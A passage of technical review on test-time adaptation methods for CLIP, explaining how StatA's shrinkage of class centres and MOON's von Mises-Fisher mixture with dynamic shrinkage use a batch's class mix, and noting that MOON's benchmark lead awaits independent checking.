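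Here $v_k$ is the average embedding of the images assigned to class $k$, and $n_k$ is the number of those images, counting partial assignments. Zanella and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1 in all their experiments. A class with 40 images then has $\beta_k=0.98$, so its centre is almost equal to $v_k$. With one image, $\beta_k$ is 0.5, and with none, the centre stays at the description's embedding.

The class mix affects StatA's labels through the class centres, not through multiplication by an estimated prior. An image usually lies closer to the average of similar images than to a text embedding, so doubtful images shift from absent classes to classes with many images. Two other terms keep the labels close to CLIP's predictions and give similar images similar labels, much as LAME does.

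*Von Mises-Fisher Mixture Model with Dynamic Shrinkage for Realistic Test-Time Transduction* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents MOON, which builds on the same rule. MOON replaces the bell curves with distributions on a sphere, since CLIP compares only the directions of embeddings. It also makes two adjustments to how far each centre may move. The first gives doubtful images less weight, using the same entropy weight as DRC, and the second blocks updates from classes that seem to be absent from the batch. The first is mild when there are many classes. An image split evenly between two of 1,000 classes still gets a weight of 0.90, so the second may matter more. MOON trains no parameters and adds about 3% to CLIP's running time.

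MOON's large lead needs an independent check, because Jiazhen Huang and Zhiming Liu worked on both the method and the TTABC benchmark. TTABC also leaves out simpler ways to use the batch's class mix, such as ROID's correction by the smoothed batch average, so it can't show how much of MOON's gain requires joint inference rather than prior correction alone.
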